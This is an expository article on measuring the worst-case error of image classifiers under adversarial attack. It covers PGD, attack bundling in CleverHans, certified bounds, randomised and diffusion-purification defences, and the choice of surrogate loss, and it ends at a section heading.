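# When a suite of adversarial attacks finds a classifier's true worst-case error

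## Worst-case error and what an attack can measure

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that scores each class on a fixed list for a given image and answers with the highest-scoring class. Changes too small for a person to notice can give a wrong class the highest score. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The central quantity in the field of adversarial robustness is the worst-case error, the share of test examples that at least one allowed small change makes the classifier get wrong. Nobody can normally compute this share for networks of practical size, so researchers estimate it by running attacks, which are algorithms that search for a harmful change. They often run several and count an example as an error if any of them succeeds. Whether the resulting estimate equals the true error depends on how one defines the error and on what one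 can conclude when an attack fails.

### Defining the error

Let x be an image written as a list of numbers, y its correct class and f(x) the classifier's list of scores. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, x has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries and f(x) has ten. The attacker adds a change δ to x. The perturbation set Δ contains every change the attacker may make. Most papers define it as all δ whose norm (a measure of size) is at most a budget ε.

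The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry of δ, ignoring sign. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker alter every pixel value at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on the larger photograph collection ImageNet. Each CIFAR-10 budget allows changes that the other forbids. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, far over the ℓ2 budget, while the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker move one value by half the brightness range, far over the ℓ∞ budget. An error figure therefore means little unless the perturbation set is known. The budgets are small because the correct class must stay the same for every allowed change; otherwise a changed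 answer might be the right one.

Real attackers do not respect such limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" but defends it because it makes robustness a well-defined quantity. The paper adds that a classifier that fails in this setting will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A classifier that withstands norm-bounded attacks may still fail under those conditions.

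The 0/1 loss is 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For n test examples,

worst-case error = (1/n) · Σᵢ max { 0/1 loss at (xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : δ in Δ }

The maximum is taken inside the average, so each example gets its own worst-case perturbation. The loss is either 0 or 1, so an example's maximum is 1 exactly when its perturbation set contains a misclassified input, in which case the example is vulnerable. Robust accuracy is one minus the worst-case error. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define it this way in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, as the fraction of test images for which no fooling perturbation exists. The average of a maximum became central to the field largely through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who wrote it with a general loss in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and proposed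 that training should minimise it.

Δ includes the zero change, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as vulnerable, and the worst-case error can never be lower than the ordinary error. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports that one CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 84.22% on unaltered images and 49.43% under attack. Its error under attack is therefore 50.57%, but the attack success rate is only 41.31%.

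### What a success proves, and what a failure does not

In principle, one could find the worst-case error by checking every allowed image. If pixel values are whole brightness steps, a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, or up to about 10^3780 candidate images per test example. Faster exact methods exist, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so the running time of every known exact method grows extremely fast with problem size in the worst case.

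An attack searches a tiny part of this space and returns one candidate. If the classifier gets that candidate wrong, the example is vulnerable, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier once. If the classifier gets it right, it may still get other candidates wrong. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it invalid to infer that a model is robust from a failed attack, since this "confuses failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier". The share of examples on which an attack succeeds is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, and one minus that share is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Running more attacks and counting an example as vulnerable if any of them succeeds can tighten these bounds but never loosen them.

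Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas the loss under a particular attack underestimates the worst-case loss. They call the shortfall the model's "obscurity" to that attack. On CIFAR-10, a defence called PixelDefend had 75% accuracy under the attack originally used to evaluate it, but less than 10% under the stronger attacks that Uesato and colleagues ran. An ImageNet defence, the high-level guided denoiser, fell from 75% to zero. For a network that Mądry's group had trained on adversarial examples, the stronger attacks barely changed the original 47%. The original evaluations alone could not distinguish these cases, and even the figure for Mądry's network is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

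An attack's reported success also needs to be checked. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers made their check stricter. Earlier editions accepted a misclassified input even if it lay outside the perturbation set by a small numerical tolerance. One program could then report a failure just outside the set while another correctly proved that none existed inside it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie inside the set with no tolerance, and the organisers ran the network on it again in a fixed software environment. The predicted class of an input extremely close to the boundary between two classes can still depend on the details of floating-point arithmetic, so strictly speaking the check confirms a success only for the network as run by particular software.

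### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker, who can at most query the network, but not the other way round.

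A gradient shows the direction in which a small change to the image raises a function fastest. The 0/1 loss stays constant until the answer flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attack. PGD therefore increases a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the 0/1 loss. A common choice is cross-entropy, which grows as the network's probability for the correct class shrinks.

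The attack starts from the unaltered image or from a random point in the perturbation set. It computes the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the image, which takes one pass forwards through the network and one pass back. In the ℓ∞ version it then keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction. (Were the loss a linear function of the image, moving each value by the full ε along its sign would be the best change available, which is the reason for using signs.) The result may lie outside the perturbation set, so the attack projects it back to the nearest point inside; for ℓ∞ this means clipping every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. In one line,

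δ ← project( δ + α · sign( gradient of the surrogate loss at x + δ ) )

and the attack repeats this until the classifier errs or the allotted steps run out. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value that the gradient keeps pushing upwards from its original level reaches the limit after four steps, and from then on the projection cancels each further push.

The number of steps an attack needs to find a misclassified input varies widely. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network at ε = 4/255, but some images on defended networks took thousands. Many of the runs that never succeed fall into a cycle, usually between two points on the edge of the perturbation set. With a fixed step size and no memory, the next step depends only on the current point,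 so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same cycle indefinitely. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack once it cycles, which saves up to 96% of the computation without changing the measured robust accuracy. A cycling run will never find a misclassified input from that start with that step size, though a run from another start might.

Attacks are therefore often restarted from random points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit set MNIST, and found that the final loss values clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima, though they conceded that isolated higher ones might exist. Such maxima matter more for the 0/1 loss than for the average loss they were studying, since one isolated pocket of misclassified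 inputs is enough to make an example vulnerable. If a random start has a one in 100,000 chance of leading into such a pocket, 100,000 independent starts will still all miss it 37% of the time. If no starting point leads there because the gradients point elsewhere, more restarts of the same attack won't find it.

### The bound from the other side

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change in the perturbation set causes an error. It may find a proof or a misclassified input, or it may time out or give up without an answer. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, gives none for a timeout or an "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

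The cheaper verifiers compute a region that is certain to contain every list of scores the network can produce over the whole perturbation set. If the correct class wins everywhere in the region, the example is robust. The region is generally too large, however, and a wrong class that wins somewhere in it may win at a point the network never reaches. A failed proof is then as uninformative as a failed attack. A complete verifier settles every example given enough time, which for large networks may be more than anyone has. The share of examples with a proof is the certified accuracy, and it bounds robust accuracy from below:

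certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 1 − share of examples an attack breaks

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both bounds on worst-case error for a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The network classifies 79.21% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy is 68.39% under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four attacks, and its certified accuracy is 65.08%, so its worst-case error lies between 31.61% and 34.92%. Each image in the 3.31-point gap is either vulnerable but missed by all four attacks, or robust but not provably so by the verifier, and the two totals are not enough to determine how many there are of each.

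The bracket is this narrow because Melis and colleagues trained the network to be easy to verify. They did so with the help of a "teacher" network of the same architecture, which they had trained only on adversarial examples. The teacher has a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 72.41%, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They therefore put the teacher's certified accuracy at roughly zero, though ten images are a small basis for that estimate. The teacher's worst-case error is thus at least 27.59%, with almost no useful upper bound, as is usually the case for networks that nobody trained for verification.

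### Worst change or worst example

"Worst case" can also mean the highest loss on any input the data distribution can produce, which the definition above does not cover. Uesato and colleagues distinguish this from the average, over examples, of the loss under each example's worst change. With the 0/1 loss, the highest loss is a coarse measure because it equals 1 if the classifier gets a single possible input wrong. One can still ask how badly a classifier does on its most fragile examples, which an average over the test set does not show.

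The audit by Jung and Szyller, published in November 2026, targets those examples by planting some. They chose 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images for lying close to a boundary between classes, and replaced each correct label with the most likely wrong one. After adversarial training on the altered data, the network had learned the false label for 67.40% of these images, which they call canaries. On these, PGD with a budget of 8/255 restored the original label in 91.10% of cases, while the ordinary attack success rate at the same budget was 36.82%. The higher figure shows how much weaker than average a network can be on particular inputs. It does not mean that the ordinary attack missed anything on the test set, because the auditors picked the canaries to be fragile and gave them labels that the rest of the training data contradicts.

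### Sampling error

The worst-case error is a fraction of one finite test set, so it has sampling error as a prediction for new images, and no attack can remove that. Each example contributes a 0 or a 1, so Hoeffding's bound applies. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) states it for a fixed classifier and n independent examples: with probability at least 1 − q, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most √(ln(1/q) / 2n). The same margin holds in the other direction. For q = 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 images and 5.4 points with 512. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used 512 random images because its evaluation was too slow for a full test set. One ImageNet network scored 31.06% robust accuracy on those images, compared with 29.22% on the leaderboard.

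The margin of error for an attack's result applies to that attack's success rate, which may be well below the worst-case error. A larger test set narrows the margin but does not reduce the bias. Repeating the attack doesn't help much either. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four different random seeds on a CIFAR-10 network and reported in *RobustBench* a robust accuracy of 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016. That standard deviation does not reflect examples that the suite misses every time.

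## Attack bundling in CleverHans, 2018: the condition for an exact result

CleverHans is an open-source library of attacks on machine-learning models. In 2018 it gained a function that runs several attacks on the same test examples and merges them into one stronger attack. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) called this method attack bundling, explained why researchers should report the merged result, and stated when that result equals the true worst-case error.

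### Three ways to report the same attacks

Papers on defences often printed a table with one error rate for each attack. Goodfellow gives an invented example in which a classifier errs on 1% of unaltered images, and on 3%, 11% and 99% of images under three different attacks. The defence has failed, because an attacker would use the attack that reaches 99%, but the low figures can leave the impression that it mostly works. Such a table is still useful for diagnosis. If a network resists attacks that follow its gradients but misclassifies adversarial examples made for another network, its gradients are probably misleading, a fault called gradient masking.

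Some papers added the highest figure in the row, here 99%. This is the worst single-attack error, the highest error rate that any one attack in the suite (the set of attacks run on the same examples) reaches over the whole test set. It describes an attacker who tries every algorithm and then commits to one of them for all images. Nothing in the perturbation set imposes that commitment. An attacker can use one algorithm on one image and a different algorithm on the next, and the bundled error allows for this by counting an example as an error if at least one attack in the suite succeeds on it. If L(a, i) is the 0/1 loss on example i after attack a has altered it, then

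worst single-attack error = max over attacks a of (1/n) · Σᵢ L(a, i)

bundled error = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over attacks a of L(a, i)

The formulas differ only in where they take the maximum. The worst-case error takes its inner maximum over the whole perturbation set, while the bundled error takes it only over the few perturbations the attacks returned. The worst single-attack error therefore never exceeds the bundled error, which never exceeds the worst-case error.

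Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had already recommended reporting "the mean over the best attack per image" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They gave the formula in terms of accuracy, with a minimum in place of the maximum. The recommendation is two sentences of closing advice in a paper mainly about breaking recent defences. Goodfellow credits them and remarks that choosing the strongest attack for each situation is common practice in computer security. Goodfellow's report added a name, a reusable implementation and an analysis of how wrong the alternatives can be.

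### When the figures are exact

Goodfellow gives a condition for each figure:

- The worst single-attack error is exact if one attack has optimal 0/1 loss on every example.
- The bundled error is exact if, for every example, some attack in the suite has optimal 0/1 loss on that example.

"Optimal" here means best for the attacker. An attack has optimal 0/1 loss on an example if it reaches the highest 0/1 loss possible within the perturbation set. It doesn't have to find the smallest harmful change or the highest cross-entropy, because any misclassified input has the maximum 0/1 loss. (*The Best Targeted Attack*, from 2023, examines which surrogate loss leads an attack to such an input.) Different attacks in the bundle may be optimal on different examples, which is a much weaker requirement than having one attack that is optimal on all of them.

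The report states both conditions as sufficient and gives no proof. For a deterministic classifier and a fixed test set they are also necessary, as a short derivation shows. Let V be the set of vulnerable examples, S(a) the set of examples on which attack a succeeds, and U the union of these sets over the whole suite. Every confirmed success proves that an example is vulnerable, so each S(a) lies inside V, and so does U. Therefore

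worst-case error − bundled error = |V|/n − |U|/n = |V \ U|/n

where V \ U contains the examples that belong to V but not to U. These are the missed examples, the vulnerable ones on which every attack in the suite fails. The gap is exactly their share of the test set.

The optimal 0/1 loss for an attack is the highest available. On a robust example this is 0, so every attack reaches it. On a vulnerable example it is 1, and only successful attacks reach it. The condition for the bundle therefore holds exactly when at least one attack in the suite succeeds on each vulnerable example, or equivalently, when the gap is zero. A suite with this property is tight. The same reasoning applies to the worst single-attack error, because S(a) is a subset of V and the two can have the same size only if they are equal.

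The derivation needs a fixed test set because a suite could miss examples that have probability zero without changing the error rate over a whole distribution. It needs a deterministic classifier because an attack on a random one can be wrongly counted as a success after a single lucky draw.

The condition applies only to vulnerable examples. An example may still be vulnerable even if every attack in the suite fails on it, so the attack results alone cannot show that the suite has found the true worst-case error, unless the suite breaks every example.

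### Ten inputs

To see how far the figures can differ, suppose a test set has ten inputs, of which the first seven are vulnerable, and a suite has three attacks.

| | Inputs counted as errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| Attack B | 1, 2, 5 | 30% |
| Attack C | 3, 6 | 20% |
| Worst single attack (A) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| Bundle of A, B and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
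| Worst case | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 70% |

The three rates average 30%, which is the error an attacker would cause by picking an attack at random. Always using attack A gives 40%, and choosing the best attack for each input gives 60%. Input 7, the one missed example, accounts for the remaining 10 points.

An attack's success rate is a poor guide to its value in a suite. Attack C has half the success rate of attack A, yet removing either one lowers the bundled error by the same 10 points, because each breaks exactly one input that the others do not. A fourth attack that broke inputs 1 to 6 would add nothing, even though its 60% success rate would be by far the highest in the table. The suite would become tight if the fourth attack instead broke only input 7, which would give it the lowest success rate, 10%.

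Readers also need the results for each example to work out the bundled error, because a published list of rates doesn't show how much the attacks' successes overlap. If attacks A, B and C succeed on 40%, 30% and 20% of inputs, the bundled error can be anywhere from 40%, if B and C break only inputs that A also breaks, to 90%, if no two attacks break the same input.

Goodfellow gives an extreme example in which a test set has n examples and the suite has n attacks, each of which breaks one example that no other attack breaks. Every attack has an error rate of 1/n, so the worst single-attack error is also 1/n, but the bundled error is 100%. With 100 examples and 100 attacks, a paper that reported only the highest single-attack error would put the classifier's error at 1%, even though the attacks together had broken all 100 examples.

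A gap this large requires many attacks that succeed on mostly different examples. With k attacks, the bundled error is at most k times the highest single-attack error, because no attack contributes more than that rate. Goodfellow's case reaches this limit. The true worst-case error, however, can exceed any fixed multiple of either figure. If every attack in a suite fails on every example, both figures are 0%, even if the true worst-case error is 100%.

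### Classifiers that may abstain

Bundling needs a different rule when a classifier may decline to answer. Such a classifier commonly rejects an input if its confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, is below a threshold t. An altered image then does harm only if the classifier gets it wrong with a confidence of at least t. Suppose t is 0.9, and one attack finds a misclassified image with confidence 0.55 while another finds one with confidence 0.92. Both would count as errors for a classifier that always answers, but this classifier rejects the first and accepts the second. An evaluator who stopped at the first misclassification might therefore record the example as safe.

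Ordinary attacks also maximise the wrong quantity here. Maximising cross-entropy lowers the probability of the correct class, regardless of how the rest is divided among the wrong classes. With ten classes, the search can end at an input where the correct class has almost no probability and the nine wrong ones have about 11% each. The classifier gets this input wrong, but any reasonable threshold rejects it.

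The MaxConfidence attack, which Goodfellow proposed with Yao Qin and David Berthelot in another 2018 paper, instead searches for the input at which the probability of a wrong class is highest. The attacker does not need to know t as long as it is at least one half, because a class with more than half of the probability is always the top class. This reasoning fails if t is lower, for example 0.35. At one input, a wrong class might have probability 0.45 while the correct class has 0.50. At another, a wrong class might be the top class with 0.40. Only the second input counts as an error, but the attack would return the first.

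In the 2018 report's only experiment, Goodfellow bundled attacks of this kind against an MNIST network with some resistance to ℓ∞ changes. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. He compared a PGD attack with 40 steps of size 0.1 to one with 1,000 steps of size 0.04, both from random starting points. The longer attack was stronger. Bundling both with uniform random noise, which guards against gradient masking because it doesn't depend on gradients, was only slightly stronger than the longer attack alone. Bundling several restarts of each attack made a further difference.

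Goodfellow shows these results only as curves of how often the network fails under attack at each threshold and lists no error rates, so the size of each gain is uncertain. The order of the curves still suggests that the attack using more computation had already found most of the failures the other could find, and that new starting points reached failures the single runs had missed. Goodfellow points out that restarts are a form of bundling, since n random starts of one algorithm amount to n attacks, and the condition for an exact result applies in the same way.

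Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, give the missing numbers for a similar setting. They trained a network to be less confident the further an image is from the original, so that a confidence threshold would reject most attacked images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they set the threshold so that 99% of the correctly classified unaltered images passed. They ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Most attacks maximised the confidence in a wrong class, and for each image Stutz and colleagues kept the most confident error that any run found.

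The best single run reached an error of 23.6% against this network, and the bundle of all runs reached 39.1%. For a network with conventional adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Using the worst single-attack error would therefore have exaggerated the new method's advantage, giving 28.5 percentage points instead of the bundle's 16.9. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap between single-run and bundled error as a sign that their network is harder to break. But the true error could well be higher than 39.1%, because the best of the 84 runs found only about three fifths of the errors they found together, and further runs might find more.

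The error rate is the number of images with a confident error divided by the number for which some allowed change passes the confidence threshold. If an attack fails to find a passing input, the divisor can be too small and the error rate too high, so the result is not strictly a lower bound. The effect is small in this experiment because nearly all unaltered images pass.

### An attacker who can try everything first

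The bundled error is the classifier's error against an attacker who can run every attack on an image and use one that works. Goodfellow considers several attackers who may not be able to do this. Someone who can only query the classifier can still submit candidates and keep the best. An attacker without query access can test candidates on a collection of other networks and choose the one that fools most of them, in the hope that it also fools the target. A service might ban accounts that seem to be trying out attacks, but this doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the network to practise on. The assumption that an attacker can try every attack fails more seriously when the attacker has a perfect copy but doesn't know the image in advance and has little time to alter it, as might happen with live video.

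For such an attacker, the bundled error may overstate the danger. It is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case error, which is defined without limits on time, knowledge or the number of attempts. Athalye and colleagues argue that evaluations should not artificially restrict an attacker's computing power. They write that if an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against an equally robust one, the extra time has not made the second defence more robust.

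Because evaluators have limited computing power, Goodfellow suggests skipping examples that an attack has already broken, since further attacks on them cannot change the bundled error. For the ten inputs, an evaluator could run attack A on all ten, attack B on the six that survive and attack C on the five that are left. This takes 21 runs instead of 30 and gives the same 60% bundled error. However, the evaluator no longer learns the separate error rates of B and C, which might have revealed gradient masking. From 2024, work on "attack frontiers" took up the harder problem of choosing which attacks to run with a fixed amount of computing power.

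The stopping rule depends on the aim. Against a classifier that may abstain, the attacker should continue until its confidence in a wrong answer passes the threshold. To find the smallest change that causes an error, the attacker should keep searching after the first success. Sorting the examples by the smallest change found for each then gives the bundled error for every budget at once.

### Randomised classifiers

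Some defences make random choices at test time, for example by switching off random parts of the network or resizing the image by a random amount. The same input may then get a right answer on one occasion and a wrong one on the next, so each input has a probability of failure between 0 and 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the worst-case error of such a classifier with the expectation inside the maximum. For a test set this becomes

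worst-case error = (1/n) · Σᵢ max { probability of an error at xᵢ + δ : δ in Δ }

The attacker chooses δ before the classifier draws its random values. If an evaluator runs the classifier once on each candidate and counts an error whenever any candidate is misclassified, the choice of candidate depends on the outcomes of those draws. The bundled error can then exceed the worst-case error, so it is no longer a lower bound.

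Suppose that a randomized classifier gets every input in every perturbation set wrong half the time. No perturbation is worse than any other, so the worst-case error is 50%. An evaluator tries ten candidates per example and runs the classifier once on each. The chance that all ten predictions are correct is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the bundled error is 99.9%. Each added attack moves the bundled error further from the true value, whereas with a deterministic classifier adding attacks can only move it closer.

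Dbouk and Shanbhag analyse a defence that chooses between two ordinary networks with equal probability for each input. For some images, there may be a change that fools one network and another that fools the other, but no single change that fools both. The best possible attack on such an image succeeds exactly half the time, whereas it would always succeed against either network alone. The randomness halves the worst-case error on that image, but an evaluator who counts the best of ten draws would hardly notice the reduction. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that such images are difficult to obtain in large numbers, because changes that fool one network tend to fool others.

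Goodfellow's remedy is to run the classifier m times on each candidate and choose the candidate with the highest average error. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. If ten candidates each have a true failure probability of one half and m = 100, each average has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the highest of the ten will typically be about 58%. The evaluator therefore needs to fix the chosen input, discard the draws used to choose it, and estimate its failure probability from new ones. The new estimate is unbiased for that input, and since no input can fail more often than the worst one, it is again a lower bound on average.

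An exact result now requires that, for each example, some attack finds an input with the highest failure probability in the perturbation set, and that the evaluator selects that input and measures its failure probability without bias. The gap is the average difference between the highest failure probability in the set and that of the selected input, rather than a count of missed examples.

Athalye and colleagues used a stricter test against two randomised defences, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. This rule heavily favours the defender, because an input that the classifier gets wrong half the time would count as a success only once in 1,024 tests. Both defences still failed so clearly that the choice of rule hardly matters. Accuracy fell below 10% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 for the defence that drops random neurons, and to 0% for the one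 that randomly resizes and pads the image.

### Counting errors in diffusion-based purification

The choice matters a great deal for diffusion-based purification. This defence adds new random noise to an image each time it runs, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic images) and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on one such defence using 100 steps of PGD, starting from 64 correctly classified ImageNet images. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 steps, but only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at all 100 steps. The paper uses the lower figure to estimate worst-case robustness. Some images may have been more vulnerable at an earlier step than at the end, but with only one noise draw per step, the experiment cannot distinguish a worse input from an unlucky draw.

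Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that stopping at the first draw that produces an error can overstate an attack's success. They tested this by saving attacked images and purifying them again. The published robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence against DiffAttack was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and re-evaluated the saved images, the accuracy was 55.49% with one fresh purification per image and 61.57% with fifty. For a second defence, the published accuracy was 54.69%, and the re-evaluated accuracy was 64.70% with one purification and 67.65% with fifty.

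These differences have more than one cause. The published figures evidently come from different images: for the second defence, the published accuracy without any attack is 100%, compared with 89.80% in the re-evaluation. The fifty purifications also change the classifier as well as reducing noise, because Du and colleagues combine them into one prediction, which is steadier than a prediction from a single purification. If an input fails in 40% of purifications, a classifier that purifies once gets it wrong 40% of the time, whereas one that combines fifty nearly always gets it right. For the defence that purifies once, the result with a single fresh draw therefore matches the definition of worst-case error more closely, although it is noisy. On a set of 60 images, three repetitions with one draw gave accuracies between 48.33% and 58.33%, while fifty draws narrowed the range to between 55.00%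 and 58.33%.

The defences scored higher under correct counting, but they were still not strong. Du and colleagues also built an attack that computes exact gradients through the whole purification, whereas DiffAttack approximates them. With the same counting method and fifty purifications, this attack reduced the two defences' accuracy to 42.75% and 35.29%. The published 46.88% therefore understated the defence's accuracy against the attack used to measure it, but still overstated its worst-case accuracy.

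Counting any error among several draws is the right method for a different question, which is whether an attacker who can retry will succeed at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly, in which case a single evaluation understates the risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, give the examples of spam and phishing filters, where one success is enough and the attacker can keep trying. If a classifier gets an input wrong half the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time.

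Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack against DiffPure, a widely studied purification defence, on 256 CIFAR-10 images and scored ten purifications of each image under two rules. Robust accuracy was 17.19% when any wrong answer among the ten counted as a failure, and 39.45% when the classifier answered by majority vote. The two figures are for different defences facing different attackers, so neither is an estimate of the other.

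Even when an attacker can resubmit an image, the evaluator has to count only the draws that the attacker would get from the live system. Kassis and colleagues describe a protocol that checks ten purifications at every step of the attack, which runs for up to 100 steps or until it succeeds. An image may therefore face as many as 1,000 draws. If each draw had a 1% chance of an error, an attacker who submitted one finished image ten times would succeed 9.6% of the time, but the search would almost certainly record a success. Counting that success is correct if the attacker sends every intermediate image to the live system. If the attacker prepares the image offline and then has ten attempts, the evaluator should purify the finished image ten more times.

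## The Best Targeted Attack, 2023: which loss an attack must maximise

Gradient attacks maximise a surrogate loss instead of the 0/1 loss, so whether a suite finds the true worst-case error depends partly on the surrogate. If the surrogate is highest at an input the classifier gets right, even a perfect search will miss a vulnerable example. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen with cross-entropy, the usual choice, but not with the margin, which is a wrong class's score minus the true class's score. The paper's Best Targeted Attack (BETA) is based on this result.

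### High loss without an error

Training also replaces the 0/1 loss with cross-entropy. This is sound because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0/1 loss, so reducing its average enough also reduces the error rate. An attacker instead maximises the loss, and raising the upper bound does not necessarily raise the 0/1 loss.

Robey and colleagues give an example that works for any number of classes, shown here with ten. Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the network's probability for the true class. Suppose the perturbation set contains an input A at which the true class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The network classifies A correctly because the true class has the highest probability, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. At another input, B, the true class has 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51, so the network misclassifies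 B, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will therefore return A rather than B and miss the error. The mismatch grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a narrowly correct answer can have a cross-entropy of almost 6.91, while B still has 0.71.

These two outputs are hypothetical, but the paper's appendix describes a complete classifier with the same fault. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and gives its three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The first class is correct. The unaltered input is (0, −1), with scores 1, 0 and 0, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 0.97 at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still correct. Moving the input diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third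 class, but the cross-entropy is only 0.92. It is lower there because the second class falls far behind the true class, whereas at (0, −0.2) both wrong classes are close to it.

The outcome also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect the 0/1 loss. Doubling all of this classifier's scores changes none of its predictions but moves the maximum of the cross-entropy to about (0.48, −0.36) and its mirror image, both of which are misclassified.

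An attack can thus miss an error because it maximises the wrong loss or because it fails to find the maximum. *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) separates these causes by defining three error rates: the true worst-case error, the error rate at the exact maximisers of the surrogate, and the error rate at the inputs that a particular search returns. A better search closes only the gap between the last two, and it can even make an attack less effective. In the three-class example, ascent in small steps from an offset of (0.4, 0) passes through misclassified inputs on its way to the correctly classified maximum. An attack that checks every step would therefore succeed from that start, but one that jumped straight to the maximum would fail.

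### When cross-entropy is safe

Let mₖ be the margin of wrong class k, meaning its score minus the true class's score. Dividing the exponentials in the definition of cross-entropy by that of the true class's score gives

cross-entropy = ln( 1 + Σ exp(mₖ) ), summed over the wrong classes k

With two classes there is only one margin, m, and the cross-entropy is ln(1 + eᵐ). This increases with m, so the same inputs maximise both losses, and attacking cross-entropy is in principle as good as attacking the margin.

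With K classes, the sum has K − 1 terms. If the answer is right, every margin is negative and every term is below 1, so the cross-entropy is below ln K. If the answer is wrong, at least one margin is zero or more, so the sum is at least 1 and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, derive both bounds and show that neither can be improved. They lead to three cases for the highest cross-entropy in a perturbation set:

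- Above ln K, the maximiser is certain to be an error.
- Below ln 2, the perturbation set contains no error.
- In between, the maximiser may be classified correctly even though the set contains an error.

With K classes, an error is certain if the true class has a probability below 1/K and impossible if it has a probability above 1/2. Between these limits, the cross-entropy loss doesn't determine whether the input is misclassified. This range of losses runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Inputs A and B lie near opposite ends of the ten-class range, but A is classified correctly with a loss of 2.21, while B is misclassified with a loss of only 0.71.

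Large scores cause a different problem, because the gradient of the cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, all these weights are close to zero, and a computer's limited precision can round the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction. The gradient of a margin loss has no such weights. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* that Carlini and Wagner turned to margin losses in 2017 for this reason.

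### Why the margin solves the 0/1 problem

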